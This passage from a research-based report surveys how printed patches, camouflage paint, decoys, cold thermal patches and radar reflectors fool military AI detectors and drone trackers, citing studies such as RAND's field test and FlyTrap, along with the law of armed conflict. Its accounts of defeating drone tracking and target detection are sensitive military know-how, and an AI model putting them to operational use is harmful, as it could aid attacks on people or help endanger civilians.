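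Shrestha and colleagues also tested a plain decal of the same size, a control that would be useful in more of this research. Against four detectors that draw boxes around vehicles, the computed decal succeeded in 3–7% of cases and the plain one in 1–5%. At least half of the apparent effect therefore came simply from covering part of the vehicle.

### RAND's Jeep

In RAND's field test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in California while a professional drone photographer filmed it from heights of 0 to 400 feet. They put some patches on the Jeep and others on the ground along its route. The main ones were squares of matte paper four feet (1.2 metres) across. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details, and Zhang and colleagues published the policy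 report in December 2022.

The team attacked three detectors that all used the Faster R-CNN architecture. One was trained on satellite images, one on photographs taken from aircraft, and one on drone pictures of a Humvee. The team had full knowledge of all three.

The researchers first pasted the patches into pictures digitally. The table gives each detector's average precision, which is higher when the detector finds more objects and lower when it makes false reports. A perfect score is 1. The random pattern is a control, the same size as the large patch.

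| Training pictures | No patch | Random pattern | Small patch | Large patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Aircraft | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Drone | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a fall in detection rates to nearly zero. That is accurate for average precision with the large patch, but the satellite detector hardly worked even without the patch. The drone detector still found most of the Humvees when the patch was present. Its average recall, which measures how many of the real objects a detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. Its precision collapsed because the patch produced many false detections, which a human analyst would have had to sort through.

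The patches did much worse outdoors. At a height of about 100 feet, they made the detectors identify the Jeep as two objects instead of one. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, so the effect disappeared. Hartnett and colleagues are harsher and write that they could not find a single frame in which a patch worked as intended. The two accounts are compatible, since detecting the Jeep as two objects doesn't hide it and a drone would still have a target.

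The attack was weak in several ways, so a different patch might still hide a vehicle from the air. The team computed the satellite patch for images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so its width of 160 pixels corresponded to 48 metres on the ground. They then printed it 1.2 metres wide, about one-fortieth of that size. In a digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. Only one of the patches was computed using expectation over transformation, and then only for changes of size.

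The patches were also poorly suited to hiding a vehicle, because the method raised the detector's total loss, in practice largely by creating false objects inside the patch. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that it makes little sense to put such a patch on a vehicle meant to stay hidden, and say they did so because it was a convenient way to film the patch against many backgrounds. The printed patches still produced false detections in close-up mobile phone photographs, so printing alone had not made them ineffective.

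Zhang and colleagues conclude that patches would have to be at least the size of football fields to work at real surveillance distances. Their example is an aircraft at 25,000 feet viewing a target 250 kilometres away. Patches of that size could protect only objects that rarely move, and the researchers consider it infeasible for a mobile vehicle to carry a patch on its roof or in its camouflage paint.

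This is convincing for high-altitude surveillance but less informative about small drones. The patch's effect depends on how many pixels it covers in the picture, which varies with the lens as well as the distance. If a four-foot-wide patch has an effect at 100 feet, it would have to be about 40 metres wide to have the same effect at one kilometre with the same camera. A zoom lens would reduce the width needed, but would also give the detector a better view of the vehicle. The study also left out decoys and used only a few detectors of its time, none optimised for the desert.

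Later evidence is mixed. Shrestha and colleagues printed their decal for two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to real heights of about 12 to 49 metres. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, though with so few trials the true success rate could be as high as 13%. It succeeded only once, at the closest distance, which was below that range. Shrestha and colleagues also cite an experiment by Du and colleagues, who put patches on and near real cars and reported that the attack worked through an overhead camera as well as on the computer.

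### Umbrellas against drones that follow people

The best evidence that a printed pattern can make a flying system fail comes from drones that use a camera to follow a person. The operator selects the person, and the software stores that part of the picture as a template. In each new frame, it finds the best match and draws a box around it. Such a drone usually can't measure distance directly, so it relies on the size of the box. If the box shrinks, the software treats the person as having moved away and flies the drone forward until the box returns to its original size.

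Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, used this to pull drones towards their targets. The person opens an umbrella with a computed pattern and points it at the drone, and the tracker then draws a box around a small part of the umbrella instead of the person. If the drone starts at distance d₀, it comes to rest at

d = λ·r·d₀

where λ is the size of the umbrella relative to the person and r is the size of the false box relative to the umbrella. If the umbrella is as large as the person and the false box is half as large as the umbrella, a drone that starts at 12 metres ends up at 6. An ordinary pattern has no further effect at that point. The researchers therefore computed a second kind with a cascade of smaller shapes, so that the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches. They used expectation over transformation as well, but for a narrow range of conditions. The umbrella could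 point up to 5 degrees away from the camera and turn by up to 20 degrees around its own axis.

They first tested the umbrellas on a drone they had built, whose tracking models they knew. For safety, someone carried the drone forward until the box regained its original size, from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. The umbrellas brought the drone to within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in every trial, but some trials began inside that range. The result for half a metre, where a person can hit the drone with the umbrella, is more informative. The cascade patterns pulled the drone that close in every trial and the ordinary patterns in none.

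Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones without access to their software, ten times each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | started closer | started closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | started closer | started closer | 80% |

They also captured a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun after the umbrella had drawn it in. In these cases the mission fails completely, because the operator loses the drone as well as the picture. But with only ten flights, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

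Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. It carried an ordinary pattern, computed for a tracker called MixFormer, that looks like a standing person. In digital tests on trackers that the researchers knew, a plain photograph of the target on the umbrella scored 36% on their main measure of success, slightly more than the ordinary computed patterns at 34%. The cascade patterns reached 54%, but averaged only 4% on trackers other than the one they were computed for, compared with 13% for the ordinary patterns. The umbrella that worked on the commercial drones may therefore have worked partly as a decoy, a small picture of a person that the tracker treated as the same person further away. The photograph did worse when the person or the place was new, so a computed pattern still has an advantage for someone who doesn't know where the drone will find them.

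The attack would be of little use against the Hornet in the earlier example, because a strike drone is meant to reach its target and nobody on the ground gains by pulling it closer. The umbrella is better suited to a small surveillance drone that keeps a fixed distance. Xie and colleagues designed it for tracking within 20 metres, and filming from further away suggested it might work at 30 or 40. The person also has to notice the drone, turn towards it and hide behind the umbrella.

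### Vehicle camouflage and thermal cameras

A drone can't see a flat patch from the other side of a vehicle. Several groups therefore compute a pattern for the vehicle's whole surface, usually in a driving simulator, where they can render the vehicle from every direction. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested its pattern at eight camera elevations from 0 to 60 degrees and at every two degrees around the car.

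The tests outside the simulator used model cars, so they were less realistic than the phrase "physical world" suggests. The same group printed its pattern on cars at a scale of 1:24. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66–73% against three groups of detectors, measured on a 1:18 model. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used cars 18 centimetres long, placed in front of projected photographs, and reports that there were too few pictures for a reliable precision score. All these tests measured whether a detector missed or mislabelled the car, and none included a drone carrying out a mission.

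A model car is a reasonable substitute for some purposes, since a 1:18 model two metres from the camera takes up as much of the picture as a real car at 36 metres. But Shrestha and colleagues, who used models themselves, caution that they don't reproduce the surface finish of a full-size vehicle, the air between it and the camera, or the movement of the aircraft. In RAND's test, sun glare on the Jeep and the dust it threw up changed the pattern that the camera recorded.

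Soldiers could wear computed patterns too. *VFACamou* (2026) presents clothing meant to hide personnel from drone reconnaissance. It criticises earlier work for neglecting changes in light, scale and viewpoint, and notes that people can easily spot most such patterns. A bright pattern might hide a soldier from the software but draw the attention of the drone's pilot, so the designers also tried to make theirs blend into its surroundings.

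Patterns designed for visible-light cameras do not carry over directly to thermal cameras, which armed forces use at night. *AdvDyn* (2026) explains that these patterns depend on how a surface reflects colours, while a thermal camera records the heat the surface gives off. A red square and a green square at the same temperature can look identical to a thermal camera. The attacker therefore has to create contrasts in emitted heat, using materials that are colder than their surroundings or that radiate differently at the same temperature.

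*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) describes an outdoor test in which pedestrians wore cold patches in computed shapes to evade YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. The patches worked every time at 4.8 to 6 metres and more than 85% of the time at 8.4 metres, the longest distance tested. They worked less well at longer range because a more distant pedestrian takes up fewer pixels and the fine contrasts blur. The test measured only the detector's output, so it shows that the software can miss a person, but not that the person could get past a guarded position. A cold patch presumably also loses its effect as it warms up, which would limit how long a soldier could rely on it.

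A single pattern may deceive both visible-light and infrared cameras. *CDUPatch* (2025) predicts how different printed colours will appear in infrared and uses this to design one patch for detectors that combine visible and infrared pictures. The paper reports that the patch, when placed on a real car, still worked against a variety of backgrounds and on models not used to compute it, but that distance, viewing angle, patch size and the car's position limit its effect.

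### Where patterns can stop a mission

Most of the successes outside a simulator came at short distances, about 12 metres or less for the umbrella on commercial drones and under 10 metres for the cold patches. The computed decals did best below 30 metres, and only in simulation. The attacker also knew the model in most of the successful tests. The umbrella is the main exception, but most of its patterns failed on products whose software the researchers didn't know.

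A patch that works only at short range usually works too late to stop a strike drone. At one kilometre, where target recognition already works in Ukraine, a patch on a truck's roof covers very few of the camera's pixels. If the patch starts to work at 30 metres and the drone flies at 30 metres a second, the software loses the truck one second before impact, when the drone is already pointing at it. The drone may hit the truck anyway, much as the simulated car in the driving study stopped for a sign that its software had detected in time. To save the truck, the pattern would probably have to make the drone steer away, which is harder than lowering the software's detection score.

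An attack is more likely to work when the system makes its decision close to the target and from a direction the attacker can predict. A fixed camera at a gate records every visitor at roughly the same distance and angle. An attacker who has obtained its model can compute a pattern for those conditions, which makes the pattern stronger than one designed for many conditions, and can test it beforehand on a copy of the camera. A ground robot at a checkpoint is similarly vulnerable. A surveillance drone circling at 400 feet is much harder to deceive because it sees a vehicle from many angles, and the pattern has to work from nearly all of them.

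## Camouflage, decoys and behaviour the model has not seen

An attacker needs a model and expertise to compute a pattern that hides a truck, but not to use paint, old tyres or plywood. Both sides in Ukraine have used such materials in ways that may confuse software. An attacker can make a real target look unlike anything in a detection model's training pictures, so that the model misses it, or build a decoy that resembles those pictures, so that the model reports a target that isn't there.

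### Why unfamiliar objects defeat a model

The broadcaster RFE/RL reported in June 2026 that the forest-green paint of Russian trucks and the letter Z on their sides would be obvious clues for a model. A model won't necessarily learn to rely more on a truck's shape than on its colour, because if every truck in the training pictures is green, green paint is as good a clue as six wheels.

Suppose, to simplify, that a truck's score of 0.85 consists of 0.40 for its shape, 0.30 for its green paint and 0.15 for the Z. If white stripes hide only the green, the score falls to 0.55, and a drone with a threshold of 0.50 still reports the truck. If the stripes cover the Z as well, the score falls to 0.40 and the drone doesn't report it. Real networks mix their clues together, so whoever paints the truck has to guess which clue matters, and the stripes could raise the score.

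Researchers call a picture that differs from the training data "out of distribution". This is the distributional shift described earlier, except that an opponent causes it on purpose.

Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that designers accept some of this weakness to avoid misidentifying civilian vehicles. A force that trains a model to find military buses keeps the category narrow so that the model doesn't report school buses, even though this makes a military bus easier to hide with a coat of paint.

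### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

The best evidence that unfamiliar behaviour can defeat a detector comes from a DARPA test described in Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* and retold in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. DARPA was developing a robotic system to warn infantry squads of approaching people. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot before it detected them.

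All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre that people are harder to recognise than tanks, because a tank looks the same when it moves, while a walking person looks different from a standing one. The software's training data showed people walking, and a box moving along the ground looked little like that, though a simple motion detector would presumably have noticed it.

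Unlike the cases from Ukraine, this test measured what the AI did, but it was very small. The robot detected none of the eight attempts, which is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 31%, or 39% if each pair that moved together counts as one attempt. Neither Task & Purpose nor Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) reports how often the robot detected Marines who walked up to it normally that day, so the detector may have been poor in general.

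DARPA told Business Insider that the robot was an early prototype and that the next experiment went better than expected in a much more challenging environment, but it gave no figures. The date of the test is unclear, and Scharre said the result did not represent what AI could do by 2023. The test is good evidence of how this kind of failure happens, but poor evidence of how often a current detector would fail.

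### Tyres on bombers

A satellite photograph from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber at Russia's Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and along the top of its fuselage. Later pictures show other aircraft with the same covering. Some observers thought the tyres were armour against drones. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that they might break up the aircraft's infrared outline and confuse cruise missiles that compare sensor images with stored ones. It said the method's effectiveness was unknown.

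The timing suggests the tyres were meant to counter missiles rather than AI drones. By then, Ukraine had Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles, which use infrared imaging to find their targets at the end of the flight. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), in February 2024 Ukraine's digital minister was still promising a drone with machine vision comparable to Russia's Lancet-3. A seeker that matches images doesn't necessarily contain a trained model, so the tyres may not have been a defence against AI.

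The link to AI comes mostly from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. At a panel in September 2024, she called a plane with tyres on its wings a "classic unclassified example" of something many computer vision models have difficulty recognising. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treats this as official confirmation of Russia's purpose, but her quoted remarks only describe how models behave and include no test results or evidence of Russian intentions.

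On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones launched from containers inside Russia reached several air bases. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) describes footage of drones closing in on Tu-95 bombers that had tyres on their wings. The footage also shows drones landing on two radar aircraft, one covered with tyres and the other with what look like sandbags. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that Ukraine's security service claimed 41 aircraft damaged or destroyed, while satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed.

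The tyres did not keep these drones away. But the footage is weak evidence about AI, because it doesn't show whether a pilot or software was steering at the end, and a pilot would recognise a bomber under tyres at once. The security service also chose which clips to release. A fair test would compare how often the same software finds covered and uncovered aircraft.

### Stripes on trucks

The striped trucks are closer to the tarpaulin in the earlier examples. In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began publishing pictures of military trucks painted black and white. In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) identifies Ural and KAMAZ trucks in at least two patterns, one of fairly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls, which extend over the wheels. The photographs show that the paint exists, but not how many trucks have it.

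Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) quotes a Russian military blogger who says the paint is meant to confuse enemy drones' guidance systems. The motive is plausible. Ukraine's medium-range strikes quadrupled between February and May, and a monitoring group located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*.

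Experts disagree about whether the stripes work. De Cubber says they would certainly affect a detector whose training data lacked them. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, thinks the method may be more effective than many people realise, for the same reason. The Ukrainian publication Defence Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, expects little effect on a human operator, who may not notice the paint through a thermal camera. Newdick likewise says the paint may not hinder infrared sensors.

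Костенко reports another objection from Ukrainian analysts. They argue that the "dazzle" paint of the First World War misled optical rangefinders aimed at large, distant ships, and that machine vision works on completely different principles. This is a good reason not to cite those ships as evidence that the paint on the new trucks works. But it doesn't address Humphreys's argument, which depends on the training data and would apply to any unfamiliar paint.

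Separating the search for a target from the final attack resolves much of the disagreement. According to RFE/RL, the Hornet's operator reportedly selects an object, which the AI may have flagged, and the drone then dives at it. One person could oversee several drones this way. That person would immediately recognise a striped truck if they looked at the right picture, but they may not look if the software has flagged nothing. The stripes could therefore help when one person supervises six drones, but would do little against a pilot who watches one drone's video from start to finish.

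The stripes could also put the driver in more danger. A person notices a striped truck sooner than a green one. Newdick adds that engineers could train drones to look for the pattern, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. On a road shared by military and civilian trucks, the paint would then let the drone tell them apart, which is its hardest problem.

None of these sources reports a measured effect. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that both sides keep adapting but declined to give specifics. The count of 130 located strikes can't show an effect, because it doesn't separate striped trucks from plain ones or strikes with AI from strikes without it. A photograph of a burnt-out striped truck would show only that the paint failed once, possibly against a drone with a human pilot.

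### How much AI there was to deceive

For most of the war, there was little AI targeting for camouflage to defeat. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. That was about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer still called machine vision "raw" after almost two years of tests. He said small attack drones had trouble following moving targets and their cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres. CSIS gives an average range of one kilometre, so performance probably varied a good deal between products.

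The same institute describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. It is unclear from the footage whether the vehicle's crew did anything to cause this. If the vehicle had been painted with stripes, the crew might well have credited the paint for the miss. Stories of drones that missed are therefore weak evidence that any kind of camouflage works, as long as the drones also miss for unrelated reasons.

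By February 2026, AI had become more common but still mostly assisted people. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping the MilTech War* that most applications at the front were narrow, such as guidance in the last part of the flight, route correction and tracking, while people kept control over lethal decisions. In July 2026, Humphreys' UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory wrote in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* that remote human operators still flew the battlefield drones. Brave1's spokesman says a human always authorises a strike.

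Some weapons may select and strike targets without human approval. The Institute for the Study of War cites reports from May 2025 of a Russian swarm drone that does this, and Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day in tests. Anything that misleads the software in such a weapon can change what the weapon hits, whereas in most of the other systems it changes what the software suggests to a person.

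### Decoys that look like air defences

A decoy imitates a target the model has learned to recognise, unlike unfamiliar paint, which exploits gaps in what the model has learned. The War Zone reported in 2024 that Russia, besides covering its bombers with tyres, had painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2 and of a submarine at a naval base. A model might mistake a flat outline for an aircraft in a visible-light image taken from directly overhead, but this is probably less likely in a thermal image or one taken from the side. Satellite photographs confirm that the bomber outlines exist, but they can't show whether a missile ever aimed at one.

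Ukraine's decoys are more elaborate. Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US air-defence officers writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe imitation Patriot radars and launchers made of painted wood, metal and parts from broken equipment. A crew stays nearby to move the decoys and tend them after a strike, as it would with real equipment. The real units switch on their radars sparingly, so a decoy that emits nothing doesn't stand out. Some decoys also have reflectors that imitate a target's radar echo. Russian reconnaissance often relies on low-resolution video from cheap drones, in which the decoys can pass for real equipment.

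The evidence that the decoys work is indirect. Russian officials claimed at least five destroyed Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still operating Patriots. Alexander and Burlison consider this proof that the decoys worked. Russia certainly made false claims, but some of them may have been propaganda or may have counted a single launcher as a whole system. The analysts in their account are also people, and the article doesn't measure any effect on an AI.

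Whether software would do better is unclear. CSIS reports that AI-powered software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but its summary gives no success rate. The same study lists camouflaged targets among the things AI has difficulty tracking. A model trained on detailed pictures might notice that a launcher has the wrong generator, but neither the model nor the analyst can notice this if the video is too coarse to show the generator.

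A decoy launcher can work even if someone exposes it an hour later. By then the enemy may have used a weapon on it, and the real launcher has had time to fire or move.

### When alerts outnumber analysts

Decoys can also overload the analysts who check an AI's alerts, as in the scenario that Zhang and colleagues imagined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analysts can check 200 alerts an hour. On a normal day, the AI raises 100 alerts an hour, of which 10 are real targets, and the analysts check every alert and find all 10.

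The opponent now sets out enough decoys to cause 300 more alerts. The analysts still check 200 alerts, which is now only half of the 400 they receive. If they check them in random order, they find on average 5 of the 10 real targets, even though the AI detected all 10 and the analysts correctly judged every alert they opened.

| Decoy alerts per hour | All alerts | Share checked | Real targets found, on average |
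|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 10 |
| 100 | 200 | 100% | 10 |
| 300 | 400 | 50% | 5 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 20% | 2 |

The first 100 decoy alerts take up only the spare time of the defender's analysts. Beyond that point, each doubling of total alerts halves the number of targets found. The opponent may need far fewer than 300 physical decoys, because one wooden launcher can cause several alerts if several drones pass over it and the software doesn't merge their reports.

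The order in which analysts check alerts matters as much as the number of decoys. If the software ranks alerts by score, highest first, and the real targets score higher than the decoys, the analysts find all 10 even among 1,000 alerts. If all the decoys score higher, the analysts spend the entire hour on decoys and find none. An opponent therefore has good reason to combine the two methods, using decoys that look as typical as possible and camouflage that lowers the scores of real launchers.

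The defender can recover some of the loss by adding staff. Analysts who have exposed a decoy can also ignore that spot in the next hour, as long as the decoy stays there. This gives the Ukrainian crews another reason to keep moving their decoys.

### Why retraining answers only the last pattern

Humphreys expects that training the model on pictures of striped trucks would work. But he says that it takes thousands of images, after which the Russians can change the paint and the model has to be retrained. RFE/RL had already found a truck with swirls instead of stripes. Moore said of aircraft that if it takes six months to adapt a model to tyres on the wings, the opponent can put something else there the next day.

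Retraining the model on one paint pattern doesn't prepare it for the next, because it still relies on the paint. In the simplified truck example, new training pictures might teach the model to give 0.30 for zebra stripes as well as for green paint. The striped truck, with its Z still covered, would then score 0.70 instead of 0.40, and the drone would report it again. If the truck were repainted with swirls, it would get nothing for its paint and its score would fall back to 0.40. To handle new patterns, the model would have to give more weight to the truck's shape, which paint can't change. It might learn to do so from pictures of trucks in many different patterns, where no single pattern is a reliable clue. Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an unlimited number of patterns.

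Pictures for retraining are also hard to collect. A force usually gathers them from its own drones' video, but the software doesn't flag the trucks it has failed to recognise, so people have to search the footage for them.

The side using the drones also has some advantages. Once engineers have retrained a model, they can copy it to every drone, while the opponent has to repaint each truck. A model can also retain old patterns as it learns new ones, so the opponent has to keep inventing different patterns. But the opponent can also exploit what the model has learned. If drones learn that stripes mean a military truck, anyone who wants to waste a drone can paint stripes on a wreck. If someone paints them on a civilian lorry, a drone may kill the driver.

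### Who answers for the civilians

The law of armed conflict permits much of this. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, explains that countermeasures against enemy technology generally count as ruses, which are lawful if they break no other rule. He cites a manual on air and missile warfare that lists false optical, electronic and acoustic signals as examples. Stripes, tyres and wooden launchers fit this description well.

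Perfidy is illegal. In his essay for the Lieber Institute, *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik defines it as an act that leads an opponent to grant legal protection, with the intention of betraying that trust. Soldiers who pose as Red Cross staff to get close enough to shoot are a clear case. Painting stripes on a truck is not perfidy, because the stripes don't lead an opponent to believe the truck is legally protected.

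Kwik thinks the line is harder to draw when the deceived party is a machine. Suppose soldiers wear sunglasses that cause an autonomous tank to label them as Red Cross personnel. To a human they are obviously soldiers, so it's debatable whether they have betrayed anybody's trust. They may not know which label the tank gives them, only that it doesn't shoot. Kwik leaves open whether this is perfidy.

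He also asks who is responsible when a misled weapon kills civilians. In his fictional example, an occupying army guards a town with AI-controlled guns. Its opponent hands out toy turtles at the market, with a computed pattern on their shells that causes the guns to identify them as rifles and shoot the people carrying the toys. Researchers at MIT printed such a turtle in 2017, and Google's image classifier labelled it as a rifle with about 90% certainty.

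The answer matters because the attacker has the strictest legal duties. It must distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions, and refrain from an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive. If neither side accepts that it made the attack, each can blame the other for the deaths. Kwik's answer depends on what the side that misled the weapon intended and what harm it could foresee. In the turtle case, that side meant to kill civilians, so handing out the turtles was itself an illegal attack. Painting the stripes on the civilian lorry would also be an illegal attack if the painter wanted the drone to kill the driver.

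Decoys are a harder case, because their owner usually wants only to draw fire away from something else. Kwik mentions false intelligence that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Britain presumably wanted only to protect its military targets. The legal scholar William Boothby calls this a "parry". In his view, the side that parries doesn't take on an attacker's duties, because it isn't using the enemy's weapon as its own.

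The *Oslo Manual* (2020) also gives great weight to intent. If the deceiver chooses what the weapon will hit, or means it to hit civilians or to strike indiscriminately, responsibility passes to the deceiver. If the deceiver only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, an attacker's duties appear to stay with the force that fielded the weapon. Kwik finds this an unusual way to decide who is attacking, since the same civilians die in both cases, but his own test still includes knowledge and intent.

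Both sides have obligations, even when the other counts as the attacker. A force that sets out decoys must take care to spare civilians, so a wooden decoy launcher beside a block of flats is much harder to justify than one in an empty field. The force may not mislead a weapon if doing so will obviously cause it to fire into a crowded street. The force that fields the weapon must monitor it, make it resistant to deception and step in when it endangers civilians, even if the opponent has broken the law to mislead it.

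## Attacks on radar, audio and combined sensors

Stripes and printed patterns change the light that a surface reflects into a camera. Radars, microphones and radio receivers don't record that light, so to fool their software an attacker has to change the signals they do record, such as the echo that reaches a radar or the sound that reaches a voice-recognition system.

### How synthetic aperture radar forms an image

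Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes pictures of the ground from an aircraft or satellite, day or night and in any weather. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) models this imaging for an aircraft that passes its target at 50 metres a second, at a distance of up to 5 kilometres.

The aircraft flies in a straight line and sends radio pulses out to one side. Echoes from more distant objects take longer to return, so the delay gives the distance. If one fence post stands 30 centimetres behind another, their echoes arrive two nanoseconds apart.

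Echo delay can't separate two trucks parked side by side at the same distance. At this radar's wavelength of about 3 centimetres, a one-metre antenna spreads its beam over roughly 150 metres of ground 5 kilometres away. But as the aircraft moves, its distance to each truck changes slightly differently, which shifts the peaks and troughs of the returning waves. A computer combines the echoes from about 260 metres of flight as if a single antenna of that length, called the synthetic aperture, had received them all. It can then distinguish points 30 centimetres apart.

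Each pixel's brightness in a radar image depends on how much energy returns to the radar from that spot. Vehicles look bright because smooth metal and right angles reflect the waves back to the radar. Ordinary paint hardly affects this, so an attacker has to reflect extra energy towards the radar or transmit some. Absorbing energy would also work in principle, but Zhang and colleagues at RAND consider radar-absorbing paint too costly for objects on the ground.

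People need special training to read SAR images, so armed forces have good reason to give the job to AI. The need for training also means that fewer people can catch the software's mistakes.

### RAND's corner reflectors

A corner reflector consists of three metal plates that meet at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. A wave that enters it bounces off the plates and returns to its source. According to Zhang and colleagues, a reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, which means it returns as strong an echo as a metal ball about 25 metres across. The reflector is cheap, and a soldier can carry it.

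The RAND team trained a detector to find vehicles in SAR pictures and name their type. For the pictures, they took radar images of ten vehicle types from MSTAR, a public American collection, and pasted them into larger landscapes. They then computed the echo of a one-foot reflector and added it to the pictures.

RAND's test measured mean average precision, and counted a report as correct only if both the box and the vehicle type were right. A tester first ranks the detector's reports by confidence. Suppose the pictures contain three tanks, and the detector's four reports are, in order, right, wrong, right and wrong. At the first correct report, every report so far is correct, so precision is 1. At the second, two out of three are correct, so precision is 0.67. The detector never finds the third tank, which counts as 0. The average of the three is 0.56. The tester repeats this for each vehicle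 type and takes the mean. A score of 57% doesn't mean that the detector found 57% of the vehicles.

| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector on each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors placed at random in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector on each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide a vehicle, because the defender can retrain the model and a bright spot may prompt someone to send a camera for a closer look. The first reason is weaker than the second, because the retrained model was tested with the reflector in the same place as in training, the centre of the vehicle, and a crew can move a reflector in minutes.

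They also argue that AI adds no practical weakness to SAR. A transmitter that records the radar's pulses and sends back altered copies can put false objects anywhere in the image, and these would deceive a human analyst too. But the transmitter has to track the radar very accurately, whereas a reflector only has to be placed correctly.

### Newer attacks on radar

Lemeire and colleagues simulated four 30-centimetre reflectors on and around a vehicle. Each faced a different quarter of the compass because the attacker doesn't know where the radar will come from. The attacker does know the model, a classifier that names the vehicle in a cropped picture and is right 99.6% of the time. A search program tried different positions and angles for the reflectors and kept those that caused the most errors.

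The best arrangements of four reflectors made the classifier wrong in 69.1% of the pictures it had previously got right, compared with 7.4% for four reflectors in random positions. Three well-placed reflectors achieved 40.7% and eight achieved 82.2%. The gap between the best and random arrangements is evidence against RAND's view that AI adds no weakness, because the reflectors were equally conspicuous in both and only the best arrangements exploited the model.

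The 69.1% figure would probably be lower outdoors. The simulation did not account for the vehicle blocking the radar's view of reflectors behind it, or for echoes bouncing between the vehicle and the reflectors. The crew would also have to place each reflector precisely and start again whenever the vehicle moved. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has yet physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR system.

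A wrong label may not save the vehicle from attack. Most of the ten types in MSTAR are armoured vehicles or guns, so the software often mistakes a T-72 tank for another military vehicle. A commander who wants to destroy any armour on the road would still attack.

Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, took the opposite approach and darkened the target by subtracting a computed pattern from the pixels of ships in SAR images. The detector's mean average precision fell from 97.9% to 37.2%, and the share of ships it missed rose from 4% to 41%. They changed only stored images, but suggest that a jammer could produce the same changes. That would be difficult, because the jammer would have to cancel part of the ship's echo with a wave that arrives exactly out of step. They also didn't test a plain patch that darkened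 the ships by the same amount, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the computed pattern.

The closest work to a physical attack on SAR-style imaging is a laboratory experiment. In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) used a small radar to scan objects 23 centimetres away, as an airport body scanner does, while a second radar beside the object transmitted false echoes. They recorded about 40,000 of these attack signals and then simulated full attacks on ten programs that turn echoes into pictures, five using classical mathematics and five using machine learning.

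The AI programs were harder to fool than the classical ones they might replace. To erase an object from the picture, the attacker needed on average 0.23 times the radar's own power against the classical programs and 4.6 times against the AI programs. With the attacker's power capped at a tenth of the radar's, the attack still worked against most of the classical programs, but the AI programs produced pictures closer to the real scene than to the blank one the attacker wanted. The attack works because the radar accepts any signal with the right shape and timing.

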